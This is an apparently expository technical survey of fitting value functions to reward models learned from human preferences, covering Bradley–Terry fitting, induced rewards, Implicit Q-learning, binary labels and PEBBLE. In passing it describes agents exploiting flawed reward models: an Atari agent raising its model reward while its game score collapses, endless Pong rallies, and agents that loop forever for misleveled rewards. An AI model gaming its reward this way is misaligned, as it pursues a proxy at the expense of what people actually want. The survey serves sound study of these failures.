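# Fitting value functions to reward models learned from human preferences, and what happens when the two disagree

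## Reward models, value functions and what it means for them to agree

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program to act when nobody can write down a formula for acting well. People compare pairs of behaviours, such as two short clips of a simulated robot, and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns from those choices to score behaviour. A second learned function, the value function, predicts the total score that will accumulate from a given situation onwards, and the program uses those predictions to choose its actions. The value function is therefore fitted to the reward model, which is itself fitted to people's choices. If the value function fits the reward model badly, a good reward model will not be enough to make the program act well.

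Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the scheme up to deep neural networks. They trained simulated robots and Atari players on between fifteen minutes and five hours of human judgement, and people looked at less than 1% of what the programs did. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. The first stage has changed little since. *PrefO2O* (2026) still gives each step a score, adds up the scores over a clip and fits the sums to people's choices. Training language models on human feedback uses a closely related method, in which the "clip" is a whole response.

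### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. At each step, the agent (the program in training) is in some state $s$, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an action $a$. The next state $s'$ may be random, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state to the end of the task produces a trajectory, $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots$. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people compared segments of one to two seconds. Kang and Oh (2026) used segments of 25 steps in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*.

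Each step also has a reward $r(s,a)$, and the return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards. Many methods discount distant rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ just below 1.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, as a game supplies its score. When the reward is learned from human preferences, nobody observes it directly. The working assumption is that people's choices reflect some true reward function $r^\star$, which the learner has to estimate.

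### Fitting a reward model to choices

A reward model, written $\hat r$, is a function (nearly always a neural network) that gives a number to each state and action. Adding those numbers over a segment $\sigma$ gives the segment's return under the model, $\hat r(\sigma)$. To connect returns with choices, Christiano and colleagues used a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

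$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat r(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(\sigma^1) - \hat r(\sigma^2))}}.$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the two returns, so the probability depends only on that difference. Equal returns give a probability of one half. A segment whose return is higher by 0.5 is preferred with a probability of about 62%, and one whose return is higher by 3 with about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings used to predict how often one beats the other.

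Maximum likelihood then picks the $\hat r$ under which the recorded choices were most probable. In practice one minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum \log \hat P(\sigma^{+} \succ \sigma^{-}),$$

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs and $\sigma^{+}$ is the segment that the person chose. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round by a wide margin costs a great deal. A tie counts as half a vote each way, and Christiano and colleagues threw out pairs that people could not compare. They also built in a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people go on making slips even when one clip is obviously better, whereas under the bare formula the error rate shrinks to nothing. All of this is cheap. Kang and Oh report that a reward model takes less than a minute to train on 1,000 comparisons, against more than two hours for the value function and policy.

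The formula can be used without a reward at every step. *OPRIDE* (2026) applies it to discounted returns and, to simplify the theory, learns a model of the return of a whole trajectory. But per-step rewards are usually useful for working out which of many actions led to a good outcome (the credit assignment problem), and most value-function methods start from them.

The assumption most open to doubt, though still the usual one, is that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, imagine two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum, since nothing bad has happened in it yet, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer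 the second. They propose that people judge by regret, the amount by which the actions in a clip fell short of the best available ones. In a grid-world delivery game with human labels, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did and led to better policies. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) develops another alternative, in which people add the value of the clip's final state to the sum of its rewards. If either account is right, a reward model that assumes summed reward will include judgements about the future that belong in the value function.

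### Values and their errors

For a given reward function and policy, the value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the policy after that. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better the action is than the value of the state. The Bellman equation ties these together:

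$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The return from a state is the immediate reward plus the return from the next state, which is multiplied by $\gamma$ if there is discounting. Once a trajectory has ended, the value is zero. For the best possible policy, the average over actions becomes a maximum, $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest $Q$.

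A learner knows none of these numbers. It estimates them with a network, using $\hat r$ where the equation has $r$, and an estimate will generally break the Bellman equation somewhere. On one observed step the size of the break is the temporal-difference (TD) error,

$$\delta = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a).$$

A positive $\delta$ means that $Q(s,a)$ is too low given the reward and the next state's estimated value, $V(s')$. That estimate may itself be badly off, so a TD error of zero at one step shows only that the two neighbouring estimates are consistent, given the reward.

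### The reward that a value function implies

Kang and Oh turn the Bellman equation round. Take any candidate $f$ for the Q-function, right or wrong, and let $V_f(s) = \max_a f(s,a)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r_f(s,a) = f(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_f(s')\big].$$

This is the induced reward, the reward function for which $f$ would be exactly right. Every $f$ has one, however poor an estimate it is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a Q-function determines the reward completely when reward depends only on the state and action. Analyses of actor–critic methods, which train a value function beside a separate policy, replace the maximum with the average of $f$ over the policy's actions.

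We can compare a value function with a reward model by comparing the reward functions $r_f$ and $\hat r$. Without discounting, the difference $\hat r - r_f$ at each step is the expected TD error at that step.

In a two-step task, an error in one value estimate can make the policy choose the action that earns less under the reward model. The agent first goes Left or Right, then takes one more step, with no choice of action, that ends the trajectory. Under the reward model, Left earns 0.2 and then 0.8, while Right earns 0.5 and then 0, so the correct values are 1.0 for Left and 0.5 for Right. If the estimate for the state after Left is stuck at 0.1 instead of 0.8, perhaps because the training data rarely include that state, then $Q(\text{Left}) = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, $Q(\text{Right})$ is still 0.5, and the greedy policy goes Right.

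| | Reward model | Induced reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, first step | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Left, second step | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Right, first step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, second step | 0 | 0 |
| Return of Left minus return of Right | +0.5 | −0.2 |

Left is ahead by 0.5 under the reward model but behind by 0.2 under the reward that the value function implies. At the starting state, where the agent makes its only decision, the TD error for Left is $0.2 + 0.1 - 0.3 = 0$. The Bellman equation holds there, but the decision is still wrong because of an error of 0.7 one step later.

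### Three gaps

An agent that behaves badly after this kind of training may have a reward model that doesn't accurately reflect what people want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reproduces an example from Atari games, in which the experimenters froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's return under the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. In Christiano and colleagues' work on Pong, reward models trained only on labels from the start of training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to endless rallies. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes the version of this problem in language models, where developers assume that a higher reward-model score goes with better results on human evaluations and benchmarks. A better value function would not correct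 the reward model's mistakes and, if anything, would help the agent find them sooner.

Or the reward model may be fine and the value function may misrepresent it, as in the two-step task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes a related idea, the "reward-result gap", which is the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent seems to be pursuing, judging by its policy. The causes it lists include sparse or badly scaled rewards, stalled training and too little exploration. The induced reward is a more direct way to detect the same kind of problem, because one computes it from the value function instead of inferring the agent's goals from its behaviour.

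The remaining gap is between the value function and the true return, which is the return that people's real preferences would assign. It combines the other two gaps, which can cancel. Suppose that people care little for what follows Left, so that the true rewards there are 0.2 and 0.1. Then the stuck value function is exactly right about the true return, and Right is the better choice. Repairing the value function to match the reward model would make the agent go Left and collect a true return of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Because a value function can agree perfectly with a wrong reward model, their agreement is no evidence about whether the reward model is right.

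Experiments usually measure how often the trained agent succeeds at the task, and that figure reflects all the gaps at once. A method may do better because its value function follows the reward model more closely, or because it follows a flawed reward model less closely, and we cannot tell which from the success rate alone. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* counts it as a strength of the approach that one can test the reward model against people's feedback separately from the policy. But passing this audit guarantees little about an agent that acts on a value function that no longer agrees with the reward model.

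### Two kinds of agreement

The stricter way for a value function to agree with a reward model is stepwise consistency: $r_f(s,a) = \hat r(s,a)$ at every step, or in other words an expected TD error of zero everywhere. The looser way is return-difference consistency. It requires only that for any two trajectories under comparison,

$$r_f(\tau^1) - r_f(\tau^2) = \hat r(\tau^1) - \hat r(\tau^2).$$

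Stepwise consistency implies the other, but the converse fails, as the two-step task shows. Suppose the estimate after Left is 0.3 and $Q(\text{Left})$ is 1.0. The induced rewards along Left are then 0.7 and 0.3. Each is wrong by 0.5, but in opposite directions, so their total is still 1.0, the difference from Right is the correct +0.5, and the greedy policy goes Left.

It is no accident that the choice survives. In an environment without randomness, the induced return of a trajectory rearranges to

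$$r_f(\tau) = \sum_h \big[f(s_h,a_h) - V_f(s_{h+1})\big] = V_f(s_1) + \sum_h \big[f(s_h,a_h) - V_f(s_h)\big].$$

Each bracket on the right is an advantage. None can be positive, because $V_f$ is the maximum of $f$ over actions, and all are zero along the greedy trajectory. The greedy trajectory therefore has the highest induced return of any from that starting state. In the broken example, the induced difference of −0.2 is the advantage of Left, $0.3 - 0.5$. If the induced differences match the reward model's for every pair of trajectories from that state, the greedy trajectory is also the best one under the reward model. But a fixed dataset contains only some trajectories, and matching the differences between those does not guarantee a match for pairs that include others.

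Kang and Oh argue that the looser kind is the right target when rewards come from preferences, and they build their loss function, the value alignment loss, on it. Their argument starts from what maximum likelihood delivers. If the true reward is among the candidates that the learner considers, then with high probability, for pairs of trajectories drawn in the same way as the data,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\{\hat r(\tau^0) - r^\star(\tau^0)\} - \{\hat r(\tau^1) - r^\star(\tau^1)\}\big)^2\Big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{\kappa^2 \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{M}.$$

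Here $M$ is the number of labelled pairs, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure and $\kappa$ a constant that grows where the logistic curve is flat. More labels push the error in return differences towards zero. The bound covers pairs of trajectories, and there is no matching bound for a single state or step. Kang and Oh conclude that the squared Bellman error, which ordinary value learning minimises, "is not compatible" with preference-based learning.

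That objection is too strong if taken literally. A value function with stepwise consistency also gets every return difference right, so requiring stepwise consistency loses nothing in the ideal case. The objection has force when the fit is only approximate, as it always is. A stepwise loss then fits the value function to per-step rewards that the preference labels don't individually support, and an error in one of those rewards can spread to the values of earlier states.

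### What the labels leave open

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) states that preferences "identify rewards only through return differences". Two features of the reward drop out of these differences when the segments have equal length.

One ambiguity in a learned reward model is the level of its rewards. If we add 1 to every reward in the two-step task, Left earns 1.2 and then 1.8, for a return of 3.0, and Right earns 1.5 and then 1, for a return of 2.5. The difference is still 0.5. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, call this a shift ambiguity. Christiano and colleagues noted that "the position of the rewards is underdetermined" and rescaled their model's output to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. The choice of level is harmless if all episodes are the same length, but can change which policy is best if they are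 not.

Comparisons of whole trajectories also leave open how reward is divided among steps. If 0.3 is moved from the second step of Left to the first, so that each earns 0.5, no such comparison will reveal the change. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Here $\Phi$ is 0.3 after Left and zero elsewhere. Along a trajectory the additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state. Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons of full trajectories from the start, with Bradley–Terry noise, determine the reward only up to potential shaping in which $\Phi$ has the same value at every starting state, and do not constrain it on steps that no trajectory from the start can reach.

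Some sets of comparisons do fix the division, however. In the same paper, Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of fragments of every length determine the reward on every possible step. They allow a single step to be compared with an empty fragment, and if a person repeats that comparison many times, the frequency of the two answers reveals the step's reward. Real datasets contain only a finite number of comparisons between segments of one fixed length, and Skalse and colleagues left the effect of limits on length to future work.

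Two 25-step segments that start one step apart share 24 steps, so a comparison between them depends only on the rewards at the first step of the earlier segment and the last step of the later one. But on a long trajectory that never revisits a state, adding a pattern of rewards that repeats every 25 steps and sums to zero over each repeat leaves the return of every 25-step segment unchanged. Comparing segments therefore constrains how reward is divided among steps more than comparing whole trajectories does, though it still leaves much of that division undetermined.

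Preference labels reveal the scale of rewards only if people sometimes make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate at which people choose the worse segment shows how far apart the two returns are, whereas labels without errors show only their order. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that earns either a prize or −10, with equal chances. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risky action is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. This matters for simulated experiments such as Christiano and colleagues' tests, where the synthetic labels always favoured the segment with the higher true reward. With such labels, once a reward model ranks every pair correctly, multiplying all its rewards by a constant greater than 1 always lowers the loss further, however large the rewards already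 are.

These matters must therefore depend on regularisation, the rescaling of outputs, the network's architecture and its starting weights rather than on people's choices. A trained reward model assigns a definite number to every step, and the numbers that the labels support look no different from those that are arbitrary results of the fitting procedure.

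## Temporal-difference learning on a fixed learned reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is to treat its per-step outputs as the true rewards. This method first fits $\hat r$ to the preference labels by maximum likelihood and freezes it. It then assigns the reward $\hat r(s,a)$ to every step in a dataset of recorded behaviour and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. This dataset is often much larger than the set of labelled pairs, so many of its steps come from behaviour that nobody compared.

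The second stage doesn't use the preferences directly, so any advance in ordinary reinforcement learning can be applied to it. In offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset and can't try new actions, a common choice for the second stage is Implicit Q-learning (IQL). *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced IQL for datasets that already contain rewards. Kang and Oh call IQL with a learned reward "a simple yet strong baseline" and list five earlier studies that used it.

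### Implicit Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning fits $Q(s,a)$ to the target $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The maximum runs over all actions, including ones that never occur in the data. The network can only guess the values of those actions, and the maximum tends to select overestimates. An online learner would try the action and correct its estimate from the result, but an offline learner can't, so the overestimate remains and raises the estimated values of earlier states.

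IQL never evaluates an action that is missing from the dataset. It trains a network for $V$ with the loss

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb 1(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

This is a squared error weighted by $\tau$ where $Q$ is above $V$ and by $1-\tau$ where it is below. The $V$ that minimises it is called an expectile. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over the recorded actions, and a higher $\tau$ moves it towards the highest of those $Q$-values. If two actions occur equally often and have $Q$-values of 0 and 1, then $V$ is exactly $\tau$. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that the expectile approaches the maximum as $\tau$ approaches 1. At any $\tau$ below 1, though, rarer actions have less effect on $V$. If the better action makes up only a tenth of the data, $\tau = 0.9$ gives a $V$ of 0.5, and $\tau = 0.7$, the default in the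 sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives about 0.2.

The $Q$ network has an ordinary TD loss:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[(\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

Kostrikov and colleagues use a separate $V$ rather than applying the lopsided loss directly to the TD targets, because a target can be high through luck. If an action leads to a good state one time in ten, an upper expectile of its targets would lean towards that outcome. With a separate $V$, the estimate is optimistic only about the choice of action, because the plain squared error in $L_Q$ averages over what happens next.

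The policy comes from advantage-weighted regression, which minimises

$$L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

This imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage. At $\beta = 0$, all recorded actions get equal weight. At $\beta = 3$, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one with an advantage of zero. The policy does not affect $V$ or $Q$, so it can be trained after them.

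The TD loss is designed to enforce stepwise consistency directly. $L_Q$ squares the difference between $\hat r(s,a)$ and $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, which is the induced reward measured on one observed step. Minimising $L_Q$ therefore pulls the induced reward towards the reward model at each recorded step separately. Each update changes $Q$ while holding $V(s')$ fixed, so errors propagate from later states to earlier ones.

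### How reward errors spread

Suppose $\hat r$ is too high by 0.1 at one step and correct everywhere else. On a trajectory with no branches, exact TD learning makes $Q$ too high by 0.1 at that step and by $0.1\gamma^k$ at the point $k$ steps earlier. With $\gamma = 0.99$, more than a third of the error remains 100 steps earlier.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, a method for learning from mislabelled preferences, bound the accumulated effect. Let $\rho^\pi$ be the distribution of states and actions that a policy $\pi$ encounters, and suppose that the reward model's average absolute error over that distribution is at most $\delta$. Then

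$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}\big|Q^\pi_{\hat r}(s,a) - Q^\pi_{r^\star}(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The Bellman equation implies that the error in $Q$ at one step is at most the reward error there plus $\gamma$ times the error in $Q$ at the next step. If the reward error is at most $\delta$ at every step, the error in $Q$ is at most $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \cdots = \delta/(1-\gamma)$. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is $0.05/0.01 = 5$.

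The reward models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments had outputs between −1 and 1, so with this discount $Q$ could lie anywhere between −100 and 100. An error of 5 is small compared with that range, but it may not be small compared with the differences in $Q$ between actions, which the policy depends on. In a task where the reward is 0.5 per step, an action that wastes two steps lowers $Q$ by only about 1.

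The bound rests on some strong assumptions. The error $\delta$ is an average over the behaviour of the policy being evaluated, so a reward model that fits the dataset closely can still have a large $\delta$ for a new policy that visits other states and actions. The proof also assumes that the next state and action have the same distribution as the current ones, which is true of long-run visiting frequencies in a task that never ends, but not of every way of weighting states. This assumption isn't needed if the reward error is at most $\delta$ at every step. Finally, both $Q$-functions are exact values for one fixed policy, so the bound leaves out any error in fitting the value networks.

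An upper bound also doesn't imply that errors of this size are common. $Q$ can be off by the full 5 if the reward is too high by 0.05 at every step. But in a task that never ends, this constant error raises all values equally, so the advantages are still correct and the greedy policy doesn't change. If the error at each step is instead $+0.05$ or $-0.05$ at random, independently of the other steps, the errors mostly cancel, and the error in $Q$ has a standard deviation of $0.05/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, or about 0.35.

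Which errors do the most harm depends on what the agent does. Suppose that $\hat r$ is too high by 0.05 only in some loop where the agent can stay indefinitely. The value of staying there is then overestimated by 5, so staying looks better than any alternative whose true advantage is less than 5. Training a policy to maximise $\hat r$ tends to steer it into such places, so one can't count on positive and negative errors cancelling at random.

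Bad labels can do damage in practice. Cheng and colleagues used PEBBLE, a method that keeps updating its reward model during training, to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. The arm succeeded 93% of the time when 10% of the labels were wrong, but only 22% of the time when 30% were wrong, even though PEBBLE had twice as many labels to learn from in the second case. We can infer little from these success rates about how close the errors in $Q$ came to the bound.

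### A guarantee for pairs and a loss for steps

The bound starts from a per-step error $\delta$, but the statistical guarantee for $\hat r$ covers only differences in return between pairs of trajectories. Kang and Oh object to the TD loss because of this mismatch. They also hypothesize, without proving it, that TD learning amplifies errors in the reward model by passing them from state to state, while a loss on whole trajectories would smooth them out.

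Misplacing reward along a single path is harmless to an exact learner. If the reward model assigns the first of two steps 0.3 that belongs to the second, the value of the middle state is 0.3 too low, but the value of starting the path is unchanged. Misplaced reward can cause problems when the learner joins the start of one trajectory to the end of another. Kostrikov and colleagues count this joining, called stitching, among IQL's main strengths because it can produce a policy better than anything in the data.

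Suppose that the dataset contains two trajectories, A and B, which start in the same state and pass through the same middle state.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, first step | 1 | 0 |
| A, second step | 0 | 1 |
| B, first step | 0 | 1 |
| B, second step | 1 | 0 |

A and B each have a return of 1 under both reward functions, so the learned reward fits any comparison between them as well as the true reward does. With $\tau$ close to 1, IQL would learn to start like B and finish like A, which has a learned return of 2 but a true return of 0, the worst available. The best policy starts like A and finishes like B. The TD error is zero throughout, and one could not detect a mistake in either stage from the data.

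Changing the value loss would not fix the problem in this example, because comparing A with B gives no information about how to divide the reward. Comparing the two first steps on their own would provide that information. Real datasets fall between these two cases, since segments cut from different places in many long trajectories rule out many of these errors. The mismatch is a gap in the theoretical case for the two-stage method, but it doesn't mean the method fails on any particular dataset.

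### The level of the rewards

Preferences between segments of equal length don't determine the level of the rewards, so a reward model may be off by some constant $c$ at every step. In a task that never ends, this adds $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \cdots = c/(1-\gamma)$ to every value, and the best policy stays the same. If the episode ends after $T$ more steps, it adds $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which depends on $T$. A positive $c$ then favours actions that prolong the episode, and a negative $c$ favours actions that shorten it.

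Frye and Feige give an example in a small grid world where a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box recoverable. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the irreversible side effect and 0 otherwise. The careless route takes five steps and earns $1 - 1 = 0$, while the safe route takes seven and earns 1. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step changes these totals to $0 - 5 = -5$ for the careless route and $1 - 7 = -6$ for the safe one, so the best policy becomes pushing the box into the corner.

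For a general $c$, the safe route has the higher return if $1 + 7c > 5c$, that is, if $c > -0.5$. But if $c$ is positive, the agent collects $c$ for every step it delays reaching the goal, so without discounting or a time limit it does best by never arriving.

The level of the reward matters in another way if people judge clips by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that the fitted "reward" is then an estimate of the optimal advantage. Using it as a reward does no harm if its maximum over actions is exactly zero in every state. The best possible return from any state is then zero, whatever the discount, and the best action is the one with the highest fitted reward, which the agent could pick without learning a value function. But the maximum of a fitted estimate may not be zero. If the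 fitted rewards around some loop add up to more than zero, an undiscounted agent does best by going round it forever.

The usual remedy is to normalise the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread, as Christiano and colleagues did. This sets the reward level without any evidence that it is correct. The mean depends on which behaviour is in the dataset. If most of the recorded episodes are failures, the mean is low, and subtracting it gives a positive reward to steps in which nothing happens. Frye and Feige note that one could tune the mean by experiment, but that this would have to be repeated for every task and would itself be "a new type of unsafe exploration", because a bad setting can produce an agent that does damage.

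Knox and colleagues prefer to infer the reward's level from the labels. They let clips continue past the end of an episode, through steps whose reward is fixed at zero. A person may then compare a clip that ends early with one that carries on, and this comparison depends on $c$ because $c$ applies only to the real steps. In 2022 they found that models based on summed reward did very badly without this correction. The correction can help only if some of the labelled clips reach the end of an episode.

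Normalising also sets the scale of the rewards, which affects IQL's policy step. Doubling every reward doubles every advantage, which has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$. The best policy is unchanged, but the policy that IQL extracts imitates the data more selectively. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), leaving out reward normalisation cut IQL's total return by 17.2%, slightly more than any other change tested. That experiment tested ordinary offline learning, so it doesn't show whether normalising repairs a learned reward.

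### Binary reward labelling

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Reward Labeling*, keep the second stage but drop the reward model. They give every step of the clip the person chose a reward of +1 and every step of the rejected clip −1, then run an ordinary offline algorithm such as IQL on the labeled data.

Xu and colleagues prove that these labels fit the choices as well as possible if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no combination of state and action occurs twice in the dataset. Because the clips then share no steps, the chosen clip in each pair can have the highest possible return and the rejected clip the lowest, a difference of 40 for clips of 20 steps. But the labels are optimal only for explaining the choices, and they still give +1 to a blunder in the middle of a chosen clip.

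The test used nine datasets from three simulated robots, with synthetic preferences drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. Summed over the datasets, the scores were 765 for training on the true rewards, 587 for binary labels, 506 for a reward model, and 351 for Inverse Preference Learning, which learns a value function from preferences without a separate reward model. Binary labels beat the reward model on seven of the nine datasets, though several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

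When the same step occurs in both chosen and rejected clips, its labels are in effect averaged. A step in the chosen clip three times out of four gets 0.5. The optimality proof no longer applies in this case, but binary labels still did better than a reward model when many pairs shared a clip, and at least as well on two datasets with ten labels for each pair.

The method is closer to reward modelling than it looks. Xu and colleagues show that, for any one pair of clips, fitting a reward model to the binary labels by absolute error changes it in the same direction as fitting it to the preference. The usual cross-entropy loss differs in giving little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. When the two clips in each pair are the same length, the binary labels automatically have a mean of zero, which is as arbitrary a choice of reward level as normalising.

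Binary labels are also a good test of how much the $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ bound matters in practice. A label of +1 or −1 on a step whose true reward is near zero is off by about 1, and with $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound allows an error of 100 in $Q$. Yet on the three datasets that included expert behaviour, training on binary labels gave scores of 92, 98 and 110, against 87, 98 and 112 for the true rewards. The data may partly explain this, because offline algorithms stay close to recorded behaviour and an expert's behaviour is worth copying even with crude rewards. Three other datasets had recordings from earlier in an agent's training, which contained more bad behaviour to weed out. On two of these, binary labels did far worse than the true rewards, scoring 29 against 94 for one robot and 35 against 75 for another. On the third, the scores were 62 with binary labels and 63 with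 the true rewards.

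## PEBBLE: value functions under a reward model that keeps changing

An agent that learns online keeps producing new behaviour. People label some of it, and each batch of labels changes the reward model. The value function may then disagree with the reward model simply because it still reflects an earlier version.

Christiano and colleagues limited this problem by using on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's latest experience and then discard it. These algorithms need a lot of experience. Off-policy algorithms need less because they store every step in a replay buffer and train on it many times, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) uses an off-policy algorithm and recomputes the outdated rewards.

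### How PEBBLE works

Training starts without any labels. A policy that acts at random mostly produces twitching that people can't usefully compare, so for the first 10,000 steps PEBBLE rewards the agent for novelty instead. This intrinsic reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the buffer. The agent then repeats a cycle:

1. Every 20,000 steps (in the walking and running tasks), the algorithm picks pairs of 50-step segments for a teacher to compare. It favours pairs for which the reward model's prediction is close to 50–50.
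2. It refits the reward model to the labels. The model is an ensemble of three networks with outputs between −1 and 1.
3. It uses the new reward model to recompute the reward of every step in the buffer, including the steps from pre-training, which until then carry the novelty reward.
4. The agent goes on acting, and trains its Q-network and policy on random samples from the buffer.

The last step uses soft actor–critic (SAC). Like Implicit Q-learning, SAC minimises the squared TD error, but its target is $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \bar V(s')$. Here $\bar V$ is the output of a slowly updated copy of the Q-network, averaged over the policy's actions, plus a bonus for keeping the policy random. SAC then shifts the policy towards actions with a higher $Q$.

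Without relabelling, the buffer would mix rewards from every version of the reward model. If a step occurs nine times with an old reward of 0 and once with a new reward of 1, minimising squared error moves the estimate towards the average, 0.1. The old rewards lose influence only as new experience enters the buffer.

Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on Quadruped-walk, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. A scripted teacher supplied 1,400 labels, 70 at a time, so the reward model changed 20 times. Over ten runs, relabelling clearly raised the return under the true reward, and adding pre-training raised it further. They present these results as learning curves and don't give a number for the size of the gain. The test covered one task, and a higher return doesn't show how closely the Q-network followed the reward model.

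With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE also matched SAC trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. An on-policy version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. But the two methods differ in their learning algorithm, pre-training and choice of queries, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of relabelling.

### Why values lag behind

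Relabelling corrects the reward in every training target at once. The rest of the target, $\gamma\bar V(s')$, still comes from the old value function.

Suppose an agent can either leave at once for a reward of 0.5 or walk down a three-step corridor, with no discounting. The old reward model gave zero for every step in the corridor, and the value function had learned this exactly. New labels then raise the reward for the last step to 1. The table shows what happens if the learner updates all three estimates together, using the next state's value from the previous round.

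| Rounds after relabelling | $Q$ at steps 1, 2, 3 | Induced reward at steps 1, 2, 3 | Induced return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, −1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

The buffer contains the right rewards from the beginning, but the agent keeps leaving for a reward of 0.5 until the third round. Meanwhile, the value function implies a penalty of 1 that appears in no version of the reward model. This penalty moves back one step per round and disappears when it reaches the start.

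A change in the reward model can take far longer to reach the value function when behaviour repeats indefinitely. Suppose a robot can use either of two gaits, and the old reward model gave 0.1 per step to gait A and 0 to gait B. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their values are 10 and 0. New labels then reverse the two rewards. In PEBBLE, the slow copy of the Q-network moves 0.5% of the way towards the current network after every second update. Even if the current network fits its targets perfectly, those targets still contain 99% of the copy's error, so each move removes only $0.005 \times 0.01$, or 0.005%, of the remaining error. The error takes about 13,900 moves, or 27,700 updates, to halve, and only then does the value of B catch up with that of A. If the agent makes one update per step, the next batch of labels will arrive before it changes gait.

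That calculation assumes a complete reversal and treats every state separately. Updating a neural network on one state also changes its estimates for similar states, which can speed up the correction or introduce new errors. Later batches of labels may change the rewards much less, and the value function would then need less correction.

### RIME: wrong labels and a warm start

The largest change of reward comes at the end of pre-training, when PEBBLE replaces the novelty reward with a model trained on a handful of labels. Cheng and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply at this point. PEBBLE keeps the pre-trained policy but resets the Q-network. The new Q-network learns from a poor reward model, and its estimates then pull the policy away from what it learned in pre-training, more so when some labels are wrong.

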